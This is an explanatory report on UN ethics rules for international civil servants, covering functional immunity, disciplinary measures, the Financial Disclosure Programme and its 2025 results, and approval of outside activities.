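# Ethics rules, financial disclosure and immunities of international civil servants

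## Who international civil servants are and which rules bind them

An international civil servant is a staff member of an intergovernmental organization, such as the United Nations (UN) or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who takes instructions from that organization alone. The organization writes most of the rules on its staff's gifts, side jobs and private investments, and it investigates and punishes those who break them. National courts cannot try a staff member for official acts unless the organization consents. Lawyers call this protection functional immunity, and they call the organization's decision to lift it a waiver. Holding corrupt officials accountable therefore depends largely on whether the organization can detect corruption and act on it under its own rules. This also matters for proposed organizations of the same type, including an agency to oversee frontier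 AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models.

A person becomes a UN staff member through a letter of appointment, as the United Nations (2016) explains in *Status, basic rights and duties of United Nations staff members*, a bulletin that goes to everyone under its staff regulations. A driver whom the UN hires locally in Nairobi is as much a staff member as a director who moved there from abroad. Consultants and individual contractors do not have such a letter, and neither do national delegates, who represent their governments.

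The Secretariat, the UN's central administration, had a workforce of 35,231, according to the UN Ethics Office's report on 2025. Many more people work for the wider UN family. The International Civil Service Commission (2025), which regulates pay and conditions across that family, counts 29 organizations, agencies, funds and programmes that apply its statute, including the IAEA.

### The grade ladder

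Several ethics rules apply only from a certain rank upward. Professional staff are graded from P-1 to P-5. Directors rank above them, at D-1 and D-2, followed by the Assistant Secretaries-General and Under-Secretaries-General, who form the senior leadership. A P-4 is usually an experienced specialist, a P-5 a senior specialist who often leads a section, and a D-1 the head of a service or division. Support staff mostly belong to a separate General Service category.

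The pay scale gives a sense of how far apart the grades are. The figures below show the scale the Commission proposed for January 2026 and come from *Human Resources questions* (2025), a paper by the International Training Centre of the International Labour Organization (ILO) for its board. The General Assembly, where every UN member state has a vote, then approved the pay increase on which the scale was based, according to *Resolution from the UN General Assembly on the Common System* (Garwe, 2026), a circular from the president of the staff federation FICSA.

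| Grade | Gross base salary per year, lowest to highest step (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| P-4 | 109,324 to 141,407 |
| P-5 | 133,807 to 168,092 |
| D-1 | 155,232 to 196,682 |
| D-2 | 174,208 to 209,614 |
| Assistant Secretary-General | 217,448 |
| Under-Secretary-General | 239,200 |

Staff receive a cost-of-living supplement in addition to their salary and pay an internal levy in place of national income tax. D-1 is the most important grade threshold for ethics purposes because staff regulation 1.2 (n) requires everyone at that grade or above to file financial disclosure statements.

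### The Charter and the ban on instructions

The other rules rest on three articles of the UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty of 1945. Article 100 bars the Secretary-General and the staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government or other outside authority. It also commits member states to respect the international character of these officials' work and not to try to influence them. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff under regulations set by the General Assembly. Efficiency, competence and integrity come first in hiring, with due regard to recruiting from as wide a range of countries as possible. Article 105 gives officials the privileges and immunities they need to do their work independently.

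New UN staff members personally commit to Article 100 in a written declaration, witnessed by the Secretary-General or a representative. They promise to act with only the UN's interests in mind and to refuse instructions from governments and other outside sources. The declaration goes into their personnel file, and staff who return after a break of more than three months normally sign again.

Governments own the organization, but they direct it together, through votes in bodies such as the General Assembly, and the Secretary-General then directs the staff in carrying out their decisions. The ban stops any one government from bypassing the others by instructing staff itself. An official's report on a border dispute, for example, is useful to both sides only if neither of them shaped it and both believe that. The ban therefore also covers officials on loan from a government, who are probably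 under the most pressure, since many will return to the ministry that lent them. It also bars staff from asking a government to push for their promotion or letting it intervene in a selection. Staff may still work closely with a government where the UN has an agreement with it, for instance on technical cooperation.

A staff member who takes instructions from a government can be dismissed, but the staff rules contain no penalty for the government that gave them.

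### From Charter to administrative instruction

The rules under the Charter form a hierarchy in which each level takes its authority from the one above. The General Assembly adopts the Staff Regulations, and the Secretary-General issues the more detailed Staff Rules. Bulletins and administrative instructions rank below these and cover particular subjects, such as the United Nations (2017) instruction on unsatisfactory conduct, investigations and discipline. That instruction distinguishes misconduct, which may lead to disciplinary measures, from lesser lapses, which managers may handle only through administrative or managerial action.

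The layers of rules do not always change at the same time. The current edition of the United Nations' *Staff Regulations and Staff Rules* (2024) took effect on 24 April 2024, according to its library record. But the UN delayed publication to take account of General Assembly resolutions from as late as April 2025, so the consolidated text came out in that month at the earliest, almost a year after it took effect.

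The 2016 bulletin pairs each regulation and rule with an official commentary. The commentary has no legal force, but the United Nations tells staff they may safely rely on it. It is especially useful where two sets of rules disagree, as they do most clearly on gifts. The Standards of Conduct for the International Civil Service, a code for the whole UN family, let an executive head (the leader of an organization) authorize a gift from a government. The UN's own regulation 1.2 (j) bars staff from accepting any such gift. According to the commentary, the regulation prevails, and the Secretary-General has no basis for approving the gift. A staff member who is unexpectedly offered a medal at a public ceremony, where refusal would embarrass the UN, may accept it on the organization's behalf but must then hand it over.

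### The Standards of Conduct and the definition of a conflict of interest

The Standards date from 1954. In 2022 the Commission decided to revise the version that had applied since 2013. A working group of Commission members, employers and staff federations drafted the changes, the UN's legal offices commented on them, and the Commission adopted the revised Standards in 2025. The General Assembly approved them with effect from 1 January 2026, as Garwe reported.

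Under paragraph 29 of the International Civil Service Commission's *Standards of conduct for the international civil service*, a conflict of interest may occur when an official's personal interests interfere with official duties or "call into question" the integrity, independence and impartiality that the job requires. This includes situations in which officials could benefit improperly, directly or indirectly, from their connection with the organization, or could let someone else benefit. Family ties, as well as money, can create a conflict. The official must disclose any conflict that arises, and the parties must resolve it in the organization's best interest.

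The words "call into question" widen the definition. A procurement officer whose brother works for one of the bidders has a conflict even if she scores every bid fairly, because an outsider has good reason to doubt her fairness. The usual remedy is recusal, meaning that she withdraws from the matter. The UN's own regulation 1.2 (m), in its 2016 wording, is narrower. It refers to personal interests that interfere with duties or with the official's integrity, and the commentary calls the Standards' version "more comprehensive". The regulation is more specific about procedure. The staff member reports an actual or possible conflict to the head of office, the organization mitigates it, and the organization's interests prevail.

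The 2026 revision left the definition almost word for word as it was in 2013. What changed is the text around it:

- A new paragraph 30 calls for early detection and timely management of potential conflicts, backed by an internal accountability framework.
- Organizations may now require some officials to disclose relationships as well as assets.
- The warning against helping outsiders in their dealings with the organization now names member states' representatives, donors, private companies and implementing partners, and the paragraph on later jobs has grown too.
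- Credible allegations of criminal conduct may go to national authorities, in line with each organization's own rules. The 2013 text had no such sentence.
- Staff should follow their organization's guidance on the ethical use of emerging technologies, including AI.

Much of the remaining new text has little to do with money. The International Training Centre of the ILO lists racism, sexual harassment, sexual exploitation and abuse, social media and data privacy among the subjects of the changes. New paragraphs on dissent also allow staff who disagree with their organization's position on a controversial matter to say so through internal channels, but not in public.

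The Standards are written largely as exhortation, and the International Civil Service Commission recognized that organizations would have to put them into effect through their own policies. At the UN, however, failure to observe the standards of conduct expected of an international civil servant may count as misconduct, which can lead to dismissal. UNISERV, one of the staff federations in the talks, asked that organizations not apply the Standards with undue discretion. According to Garwe, the General Assembly asked the Commission to add comprehensive guidance, including on preventing conflicts of interest.

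### Immunity for official acts

The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations sets out the detail behind Article 105. The General Assembly of the United Nations (1946) adopted it on 13 February 1946, and each member state joins it separately. Under section 18, officials are immune from legal process for words spoken or written and for all acts they perform in their official capacity. They are also exempt from tax on their UN salaries and from national service. A General Assembly resolution later in 1946 extended this treatment to all staff except those recruited locally and paid by the hour.

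Immunity covers only acts performed in an "official capacity". If a P-4 officer writes an evaluation that calls a supplier's work shoddy and the supplier sues for defamation, the court must not hear the case unless the Secretary-General waives immunity, because the evaluation is an official act. If the same officer stops paying rent at home, the landlord can sue as with any other tenant. Under staff regulation 1.1 (f), immunity is no excuse for ignoring local law or private obligations. Some conduct is harder to classify, such as taking a bribe for an official decision. Staff must immediately report any question about immunity to the Secretary-General, who alone within the organization decides whether immunity exists and whether to waive it.

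Under section 19, the most senior officials, namely the Secretary-General and all Assistant Secretaries-General, also receive the privileges and immunities of diplomatic envoys, as do their spouses and minor children. A diplomat's immunity from criminal prosecution covers private acts as well, for as long as the diplomat holds the post. The distinction between official acts, such as the evaluation, and private ones, such as not paying rent, therefore matters much less for this small group.

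Under Section 20 of the Convention, officials have immunity in the interests of the UN and not for their personal benefit. The Secretary-General has the right and the duty to waive an official's immunity where, in his opinion, it would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not prejudice the UN's interests. The phrase "in his opinion" leaves this judgment to the official's employer. The Security Council has the right to waive the Secretary-General's own immunity. If a member state and the UN disagree about what the Convention means, the dispute can go to the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion that both must accept as decisive. A private person with a claim against an official cannot start that procedure, but the Convention requires the UN to provide another way to settle disputes involving an official whose immunity it has not waived.

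Section 22 covers people who perform a task for the UN without being staff, whom the Convention calls experts on missions. They have immunity for what they say, write and do in the course of the mission, and the Convention states that this immunity continues after the mission ends. Section 18 does not say this about staff, but it is usually read the same way because the protection attaches to the official act and not to the current job. Experts also cannot be arrested or detained while on mission, a protection that section 18 does not give ordinary staff. The Secretary-General can waive an expert's immunity under the same test that applies to staff.

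Even after a waiver of immunity, the UN's archives and documents remain inviolable wherever they are, so a prosecutor who wants them still needs the organization's cooperation.

Specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization have a parallel treaty, which the General Assembly approved on 21 November 1947. In its drafting report, the United Nations described standard clauses modelled on the 1946 Convention, several with narrower privileges, and an annex adapting them to each of the nine agencies that then existed. The Union of International Associations' *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988) reports that 91 countries had signed by the end of 1982 and that founders of new organizations have often used the treaty as a model. The IAEA is not technically a specialized agency and has its own agreement on privileges and immunities, which its Board of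 Governors approved in 1959.

### Discipline and appeals

Since outside courts have so limited a role, the power to punish official misconduct lies mainly with the executive head: the Secretary-General at the UN, the Director General at the IAEA. Under the staff rules in the United Nations' *Disciplinary measures*, the Secretary-General, or an official with delegated authority, decides whether to investigate, whether to open a disciplinary process and what to impose at the end of it. The rules allow nine measures and no others:

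1. written censure
2. loss of one or more steps in grade
3. a delay in eligibility for a salary increment
4. suspension without pay
5. a fine
6. a delay in eligibility for promotion
7. demotion, with a delay in eligibility for promotion
8. separation from service, with notice or compensation in lieu
9. dismissal

If the conduct was wilful, reckless or grossly negligent, the UN may also make the person repay some or all of the money it lost. Dismissal is the most severe disciplinary measure the UN can impose. Imprisonment is a matter for national courts, which need a waiver of immunity first if the case concerns official acts.

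Before disciplining a staff member, the UN must put the allegations in writing and let the person respond, with help from the Office of Staff Legal Assistance or from a lawyer at the person's own expense. Any disciplinary measure must be proportionate to the offence. A staff member who disputes the measure can go to the UN Dispute Tribunal, and either side can appeal its judgment to the UN Appeals Tribunal. Staff of the IAEA and of many specialized agencies go instead to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization.

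The UN Dispute Tribunal's *Judgment No. UNDT/2022/085* (2022) shows that judges reviewing a sanction ask whether the evidence establishes the facts, whether those facts amount to misconduct, whether the measure was proportionate, and whether the UN respected the person's rights. That case concerned a censure and the loss of two steps, for which the UN had to show only that the misconduct was more likely than not. Ending someone's employment requires stronger proof. In the case behind the tribunal's *Judgment No. UNDT/2025/060* (2025), the Under-Secretary-General in charge of management found "clear and convincing evidence" of serious misconduct before separating a staff member from service. The staff member challenged the decision in March 2024, and the tribunal was still preparing the case thirteen months later.

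Few complaints get as far as a sanction. The Secretary-General's yearly report, the United Nations' *Practice of the Secretary-General in disciplinary matters and cases of possible criminal behaviour* (2025), covers 2024, when the UN's internal investigators logged about 1,850 matters, opened about 530 new investigations on them and passed 584 matters to managers. The UN concluded 68 cases of established misconduct that year. Investigations may end long after the year they began, so these cases do not necessarily come from the 1,850 matters. Many complaints also concern curfew breaches or disagreements with a manager. By September 2025, the UN had recovered about 64 per cent of the recoverable losses from misconduct cases of 2014 to 2024. The total at stake was under $2 million. This small total is a poor guide to how much fraud took place, because it includes only losses that the UN could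 quantify and tie to established misconduct.

The disciplinary system is weakest when staff leave. According to the United Nations' *Compendium of disciplinary measures* (2026), the UN typically closes a case if the staff member retires or resigns before the investigation or disciplinary process ends, unless continuing is in the organization's interest. It generally puts a note in the former employee's file. Someone who resigned during either process cannot return to a UN job without agreeing to cooperate until it ends. The UN can also withhold final payments, and it decided to do so in 49 cases in 2024.

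In March 2025, the Secretariat opened an expanded version of its ClearCheck database to 43 UN entities, to stop people who had committed serious misconduct from moving unnoticed between them. The database lists former staff who lost their jobs over such misconduct, or would have if they had stayed. By September 2025, 28 of the 43 entities had joined. The Secretariat could not list its own consultants and individual contractors because its disciplinary process does not apply to them. The United Nations was proposing to change their contracts to close that gap.

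## The UN Financial Disclosure Programme

The UN's Financial Disclosure Programme checks staff in senior or financially sensitive posts for conflicts of interest every year. They fill in a confidential statement about their assets, outside activities and family ties, and an external firm compares it with their duties. The UN Ethics Office, an independent office within the Secretariat, runs the programme. Unlike disciplinary cases, which normally start with an allegation against a particular person, the programme covers everyone in certain posts.

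### Why the programme began in 2006

In the 1990s, the duty to file began at a much higher grade. The UN Secretary-General's bulletin *Financial disclosure statements* (1999) applied it to Assistant Secretaries-General and above.

In late 2005, Secretary-General Kofi Annan ordered all senior officials to file financial disclosure statements. The Washington Times (2006) described the policy as a response to international outrage over the UN's part in the oil-for-food scandal. The UN had run a scheme that let Iraq, which was under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food and medicine, and the Iraqi government used it to collect illegal surcharges and kickbacks. The current rules, in bulletin ST/SGB/2006/6, took effect on 1 May 2006, according to the United Nations' *Public Disclosure*. The United Nations' *What Is the UN Ethics Office?* explains that the UN set up the office in 2006, following a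 2005 summit of world leaders.

Annan filed his own statement that September, but his spokesman said the UN would not publish it. His successor, Ban Ki-moon, filed on his first day in office, according to the UN News Centre's *Secretary-General Ban submits financial disclosure form, encourages others to follow* (2007). He made the statement public later that month. The United Nations' *Secretary-General makes public financial disclosure statement* (2007) records that PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting firm the UN had hired to review the statements, had by then found that he needed to do nothing further.

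### Who has to file

Staff regulation 1.2 (n) creates the duty to file, and the 2006 bulletin names five groups:

- all staff at D-1 or above, or at the equivalent grade L-6
- procurement officers and others whose main job is buying goods and services
- staff whose main job is investing the assets of the UN or its pension fund
- other staff whose direct access to confidential procurement or investment information warrants it
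- everyone in the Ethics Office

Heads of department decide each year who belongs to the three middle groups. If the UN cannot produce a department's list, it may be unable to enforce the duty to file, as the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Malor v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2013) shows. Malor was a P-4 radio producer whom the UN had posted to its mission in Liberia as a spokesperson, with a temporary allowance at the P-5 level. He filed his statement for 2006 only in August 2009, after the UN had charged him with misconduct. He said he had never seen the Ethics Office's emails, but he still received a written reprimand. The UN argued that he had to file because his job in Liberia was normally a D-1 post. The judge ruled that only a formal appointment at D-1 counted, so his duty to file depended on whether his name was on the department's list for 2006. The UN could not find that list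 and offered the 2007 list instead, which the judge did not accept. The reprimand was removed from his file.

Heads of entities may also designate anyone else they consider necessary. They may need to do so because the five groups centre on people who handle purchases, and the person who requests a product can influence a contract just as much. Sukayri (2017) gave an example from the UN Population Fund in *Review of mechanisms and policies addressing conflict of interest*, a study for the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's external oversight body. The fund's technical managers help decide which products enter its catalogue, and one of them could hold shares in a company that makes such products. Sukayri recommended that these managers file too.

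For the 2025 cycle, 5,492 people had to file, according to the UN Ethics Office's *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026). Of these, 2,809 worked for the Secretariat and its peacekeeping operations, about 8 per cent of the Secretariat's workforce. The other 2,683 came from UN bodies outside the Secretariat, many of which pay to take part. The total fell by 510 from 2024, entirely because those outside bodies had fewer filers.

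### What a filer declares

A D-1 director in Nairobi might oversee vehicle purchases, own shares in a car maker, have a husband who works for an insurance company, and sit unpaid on the board of a local charity. Once a year, she would fill in an online form about her finances in the previous calendar year and the outside roles she holds on the day she files. The UN Ethics Office's *United Nations Financial Disclosure Programme Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) sets out what she would have to include.

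| Item | When she must declare it |
|---|---|
| Shares, bonds, funds, real estate, bank accounts, cryptocurrency | Each asset worth $10,000 or more |
| Stock options | Always |
| Income from outside the UN | Above $10,000 in the year |
| Profit on movable goods held as an investment, such as art | Above $10,000 |
| Gifts, housing, travel and other benefits from governments or other non-UN sources | $250 or more from one source in the year |
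| Debts, including mortgages | Above $50,000 |
| Leadership or policy-making roles outside the UN | Always, even if unpaid |
| Spouse, parents, children and siblings who work in the UN system | Always |

She names each asset but not its value, so the reviewer learns that she has shares in the car maker but not whether they are worth $10,000 or $1 million. The threshold also applies to each asset separately. If she had twenty holdings of $9,000 each, she could leave all of them out, even if several of the companies sold vehicles to the UN.

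Staff members who file a disclosure must report their spouse's finances on the same terms as their own, along with those of any child they support who is under 18, or under 21 and studying full time. For a spouse's salary, they give the employer's name but not the amount. They need not list boards the spouse sits on, unless the spouse has a connection with an organization that the staff member may deal with for the UN. If the spouse refuses to share the information, the staff member must send the Ethics Office a detailed justification, and the office decides whether to accept it.

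The form covers the wider family less fully. She would have to list a brother who worked for the UN system, but the guidance has no equivalent question about a brother who worked for a bidder. Nor would she have to list a debt to him, however large, because loans from parents and siblings are exempt. Regulation 1.2 (m) still obliges her to report any conflict to her head of office, but in these cases no question on the form prompts her, so the UN depends on her recognizing the conflict herself.

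If a staff member's family has its money in a blind trust, where a manager invests it without telling the owners what they hold, the staff member declares only the manager's name and contact details.

### Review and verification

The outside reviewer, the accounting firm KPMG when Sukayri wrote, compares every statement with the filer's current duties and often asks follow-up questions. If the director rents out a flat, for example, it may ask whether the tenant has ties to the UN or a government. If any outside work needs the UN's approval, the reviewer also asks for a copy of that approval, because declaring an activity does not authorize it.

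Each year a computer randomly selects about 5 per cent of filers, spread across the categories of staff, for a second process called verification. What they declared does not affect the selection. In 2025 that would have been about 275 people. They must support the items in their statements with documents from a third party, such as a bank, an employer or a notary.

The UN Ethics Office says that verification is meant to check that disclosure statements are accurate and complete, but the process is much better suited to checking accuracy. Filers do not have to provide documents for items they did not declare, and the reviewer may not contact a bank or company directly, because the information is private. The reviewer could notice that the director had left out a second shareholding if her bank statement happened to list it, but the procedure would not reveal an account at another bank that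 she never mentioned.

Most filers can also go years without verification. If each year's sample is independent and every filer has a 5 per cent chance of selection, the chance of being picked at least once in ten years is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or about 40 per cent.

Over five years, a staff member's chance of being selected for verification at least once is about 23 per cent. The actual chance varies somewhat between categories of staff, and anyone who fails to complete verification is automatically included in the next year's sample.

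### Remedies and penalties

When the review finds a potential conflict, the filer receives a recommendation, usually to sell the investment, withdraw from the matter, resign from a leadership post outside the UN, or give up an outside activity. The Nairobi director might have to sell her shares in the car maker or let a colleague handle its bids. If her charity wanted UN funding, she might have to leave its board.

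A file stays open until the filer has answered the reviewer's questions, supplied any requested documents and acted on the recommendations. This gives the programme some control over the outcome, but some remedies are easier to confirm than others. A sale of shares leaves a record, while recusal is harder to confirm because it depends on the director stepping aside each time the car maker submits a bid, which may happen long after her file has closed.

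The Ethics Office normally refers people who leave their files incomplete to the heads of their entities, who consider "accountability measures"; it does not punish anyone itself. For 2025 it reported that 1.3 per cent of those who submitted statements, or about 71 people, had not completed the process by the end of the year. If the heads of their entities designate them again, their files get priority in the next cycle.

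In the programme's early years, the UN brought disciplinary cases against staff who did not file. *Sow v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2011), a UN Dispute Tribunal case, concerns a Principal Officer in the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who missed the June 2006 deadline for his 2005 statement. The Ethics Office reminded him three times, the last time in March 2007, and the UN charged him with misconduct that October. A disciplinary panel recommended a written censure. The Secretary-General considered this too lenient and in January 2009 fined him two months' net base salary. The UN's lawyer defended the fine by pointing out that 1,700 of Sow's colleagues had filed.

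Sow blamed his workload and the online system. He had emails to the Ethics Office as evidence, including a complaint that the form had stopped working after he listed his wives and children. The judge accepted that he had tried in good faith and noted that he had filed for the next two years. She also compared his punishment with others. The UN had demoted an Assistant Secretary-General by two grades and fined him the same amount as Sow, but that official had also failed to cooperate with investigators. Another official had failed to comply two years in a row and received only a reprimand. According to Sow, that official became an Assistant Secretary-General within a week. The judge ruled that a reprimand would have been appropriate for Sow as well, and in May 2011 she rescinded the fine and awarded him two months' salary.

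Sow and Malor both escaped their penalties, one because the punishment was too harsh and the other because the UN could not prove that the person had a duty to file. Neither judgment prevents the UN from punishing someone who plainly refuses to file. But they suggest that only a light sanction is likely to be upheld if the person was merely late, and that the UN needs to keep good records.

### The 2025 results

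In 2025, 5,485 people submitted their financial disclosure statements, a compliance rate of 99.9 per cent. Of the seven who did not, one was in the Office of the President of the General Assembly and six were in entities outside the Secretariat. The UN Ethics Office reported that the review identified 201 potential conflicts of interest among 166 people, or 3 per cent of filers, and led to 237 recommendations.

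| Source of the conflict | Potential conflicts | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Outside activities | 92 | 94 |
| Financial activities | 70 | 104 |
| Family or personal relationships | 35 | 35 |
| Other | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 201 | 237 |

Fewer than half of the conflicts were financial. The largest group involved outside activities, such as board seats and second jobs, which staff often need permission for. Financial conflicts led to more recommendations than expected from their number, so some of those filers must have received more than one.

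At least some people evidently acted on the advice. Even if all of the roughly 71 unfinished files belonged to the 166 people with potential conflicts, about 95 of those people would still have completed the process, which includes acting on recommendations. The real number is probably higher, since many files stay open for more routine reasons, such as a missing document.

The 3 per cent is the share of filers who declared something that the reviewer thought needed action, not the share who have a conflict. The other 97 per cent includes any filer who left out a compromising investment. It also includes any filer who sold such an investment before filing because she knew she would be asked about it. That sale would be a success for the programme, but it would not appear in the programme's statistics.

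The rate also depends heavily on which organization is counting and what it counts. The Ethics Office calls its results consistent with earlier cycles and with similar programmes at other UN bodies. The first comparison holds, since the figure was 3.5 per cent in 2024, but the second is harder to reconcile with figures from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which reviews its staff's statements separately. UNDP (2022) reported advising 304 people on avoiding conflicts after reviewing 1,569 statements. The rates at the UN's education and culture agency, UNESCO, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are at opposite ends of the range.

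| Programme | Statements | Result | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 2025 | 5,485 | 166 filers with a potential conflict | 3% | UN Ethics Office |
| UNDP, 2021 | 1,569 | 304 filers given advice | 19% | UNDP |
| UNESCO, 2016 | 384 | 84 responses showing a possible conflict | 22% | Sukayri |
| IMF, one cycle before 2018 | 800 | 10 matters referred | 1% | Sukayri |

UNESCO's staff are very unlikely to have had conflicts seven times as often as the UN's. UNESCO includes staff from P-5 upward and asks only about assets relevant to a conflict of interest, and UNDP may well give precautionary advice where the UN's reviewer would do nothing. The variation in rates between organizations makes it hard to treat 3 per cent as a measure of how free an organization is of conflicts of interest.

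To estimate how much filers leave out, the UN would need to investigate a random sample independently. The yearly verification sample is random, but filers in it need to document only what they declared. If 1 per cent of filers, or about 55 people, were hiding a serious conflict, the sample would include about three of them. The Ethics Office's account of 2025 does not give the number of verified statements that turned out to be wrong.

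### Extra scrutiny for senior officials

Since 2016, the UN has also reviewed candidates for its most senior posts before they take office. The reviews cover Assistant Secretaries-General and above, along with the leaders of entities and field missions. Candidates declare their interests on a form that UNDP developed. The Ethics Office then compares the declaration with the duties of the post and recommends ways to manage any conflict. António Guterres, who took office in 2017, was the first Secretary-General to go through the process.

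The Ethics Office carried out 691 of these reviews from 2017 to 2025. The yearly number rose to 97 in 2023 and fell to 50 in 2025. An early review has an advantage over the annual statement because the UN can still choose someone else or require the candidate to leave a board first. This advantage is smaller if the appointment has already been made, and the Ethics Office notes that some reviews concern newly appointed people. As in the annual programme, the candidate supplies the information. Specialized agencies were outside the scheme when Sukayri examined it, because the Secretary-General does not appoint their officials.

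Each year, the UN invites officials at the level of Assistant Secretary-General and above to publish a summary of their confidential statements. They can publish only after the reviewer has closed their files. In 2025, 129 of the 146 eligible officials published summaries. Fourteen declined, citing security, privacy, or cultural or personal reasons, and three did not reply. The participation rate of 88.4 per cent was the highest since publication began in 2007.

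The UN cannot make publication compulsory under its present rules, because regulation 1.2 (n) keeps the statements confidential. There is also a reasonable argument for leaving the choice to officials, because some of them live in, or come from, places where a public list of their property could endanger their families. But publication lets people outside the programme spot omissions. For example, a journalist or former business partner who reads a summary may notice that a company is missing from it.

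### An honour system

Sukayri interviewed ethics officers across the UN system and at several development banks. By his account, many doubted the purpose of the disclosure programmes they ran and whether the programmes were worth the money. Most of the officers in the UN system thought the programmes should cover fewer people, and they were unsure how well the programmes worked. Officers at UNDP and UNESCO called theirs an honour system, in which the organization relies on staff to tell the truth.

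The World Bank's representatives said more bluntly that disclosure was useful as a "pedagogical exercise" but ineffective against corruption, because officials can easily hide an asset, for example in an offshore company. In their view, a declaration cannot reveal a fraud scheme, and only bank transfers could point to a hidden account.

The cost made these doubts more pressing. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, was paying over $500,000 a year to put 1,500 people through the UN's programme, or more than $333 a statement. It reported problems with fewer than 1 per cent of them, or fewer than 15 people, at a cost of over $33,000 each. UNESCO's ethics adviser put the average price of outsourcing at $300 a declaration and considered it out of proportion to the results. At that price, the UN's 2025 cycle would have cost about $1.6 million, or roughly $10,000 for each filer with a potential conflict.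 These are rough estimates because the price is from 2017 and the UN may pay a different rate.

Some organizations reviewed disclosure statements themselves. UNDP's ethics office, which had two members and occasional help from a third officer, reviewed more than 1,300 a year. At the World Bank, three people handled about 1,000 each. The IAEA used a simpler declaration of interests, with no external verification. In-house review is probably cheaper, but the reviewers work for the same organization as the filers.

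The programme can be defended on the basis of its purpose. The UN Ethics Office told Sukayri that the main aim was to manage the risk of conflicts of interest, and the IMF's ethics officer said the IMF's programme "was not built to be a fraud catcher". On this view, the typical beneficiary is someone like the Nairobi director, who bought her shares years before joining the UN and never connected them with her work. Filling in the form makes her think about them, and the reviewer tells her what to do. It would therefore make little sense to call the programme a failure because it did not expose an embezzler.

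This is a good but incomplete answer to the complaint that disclosure does not catch thieves. The programme manages the risk from honest officials much better than the risk from dishonest ones, because officials can hide conflicts for the same reasons and by the same means as they hide fraud. A conflict that an official wants to conceal is also likely to be more dangerous than one she overlooked.

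The UN has not always kept fraud so separate from disclosure. In Sow's case, the Secretary-General had decided there was no longer any point in filing the 2005 statement. The judge called this "disingenuous" and said that if Sow had committed fraud, his financial records could still have shown it years later. That is true of full financial records, but less true of a form he would have filled in himself.

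A false or missing declaration can still be useful after investigators discover the truth by other means. Hiding a private interest is an offence in its own right, so the UN does not have to prove that the interest influenced a decision. In a later case involving the UN Office for Project Services, for example, the judges called an official's undisclosed dealings with a business partner "blatant misconduct", according to Your Valley's *UN tribunal orders ex-official to repay $58.8 million lost in bad deals*. The Joint Inspection Unit supported disclosure partly because it raises the risk for anyone who tries to cheat. But investigators do not have automatic access to the statements. Only the Secretary-General, the Ethics Office and people with the Secretary-General's written authorization may use them.

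Sukayri recommended that governing bodies ask for a detailed report on each programme, proposing changes to its rationale and scope. The ethics officers he interviewed favoured a shorter conflict-of-interest declaration for everyone before they are hired, followed by a yearly self-declaration.

The UN's programme has kept its basic design since then. It had almost 5,500 filers in 2017 and 5,492 in 2025, and it still uses an outside reviewer and a verification sample of about 5 per cent. Related ethics practices have changed more. Pre-appointment reviews have become routine, more senior officials publish summaries, and the Ethics Office now presents its annual report directly to the General Assembly, which approved the change to make the office more independent. The new wording on relationships in the revised Standards of Conduct could also help with cases like the brother who works for a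 bidder, if the UN adds the question to its form.

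## Outside activities while in office and the 2026 race for Secretary-General

Most staff do not file the yearly disclosure statement, which records an outside job only after the job has begun. Staff regulation 1.2 (o) requires all staff to get the Secretary-General's approval before taking up any outside occupation or job, paid or unpaid.

### Jobs, shares, gifts and politics

The Secretary-General may approve an outside job if it meets three conditions:

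- It does not conflict with the person's official functions or status as an international civil servant.
- It is not against the interests of the UN.
- Local law allows it at the duty station or where the work takes place.

In practice, the head of the staff member's entity usually decides on requests, under authority delegated by the Secretary-General. The UN Ethics Office advises staff and managers on them, considering the person's actual duties and the possible damage to the UN's reputation. It also tells staff that an activity must stay compatible with their status for as long as it lasts. A role that was harmless in one post may therefore have to end when the staff member moves to another.

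Shares and management roles come under a different test. According to the United Nations' *Fact Sheet* on conflicts of interest, staff must not manage an enterprise or hold a financial interest in it if they or the enterprise could benefit from their UN position. This applies even if nobody actually benefits. A translator can normally own shares in a food company, but an officer who buys rations for peacekeepers cannot own shares in one that might supply them. Staff also may not use their office for anyone's private gain, and "office" includes working time and the UN's name, flag, money and information. An approved second job can still break this rule if the staff member does it on a UN computer during the working day.

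The ban on gifts from governments has almost no exceptions. Gifts from companies, charities and other non-governmental sources are less restricted, but staff generally need approval before accepting them. The Ethics Office answered 82 questions about gifts and honours in 2025, down from 105 the year before. It thinks the number may have fallen because staff have become more familiar with the rules. The Office deals separately with offers to the UN itself, such as free goods or services from a company.

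Staff may vote, but they have less freedom than private citizens to take sides publicly on controversial matters. Under the 2013 Standards of Conduct, they were also not to stand for local or national political office. The Ethics Office sends the whole Secretariat a note about political activity every year. Staff also may not campaign for or against candidates for Secretary-General, and a circular of 29 April 2026 reminded them of this (Deen, 2026, *UN Staff Advised to Keep Off Campaign for New Secretary-General*).

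Outside activities lead to more questions than any other ethics subject. In 2025 they accounted for 428 of the 923 requests for advice that the Ethics Office received (46 per cent). The next largest group, with 130 requests, concerned the UN's own dealings with outsiders. Questions about outside activities covered subjects including second jobs, board seats, social media and political activity. There were 445 such requests in 2024 and 406 in 2023, so demand has been fairly steady. The figures are hard to interpret because they count questions rather than decisions. A high number may mean that many staff want outside work, or that many are careful about it.

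### A paid seat on an advisory board

Suppose a P-5 economist at UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), a UN body in Geneva, writes reports on freight rates. A container-shipping company offers her $15,000 a year to attend four meetings of its advisory board. She asks for approval and describes the company, the work, the hours and the fee.

Her request fails the first condition. The company could profit from hearing about her findings early, and governments would have reason to doubt her reports once they learned the company was paying her. Recusal would not help much, because freight rates are a large part of her job. The second condition is a problem too, since the company might advertise that a UN economist advises it, and any later scandal at the company would then involve the UN. Under the third, she would have to check whether Swiss law allows someone with her residence status to do paid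 work outside the UN.

If she did it for free, the company would still have access to her, and unpaid roles also need approval. If the company paid her in shares, the rule on financial interests would also apply.

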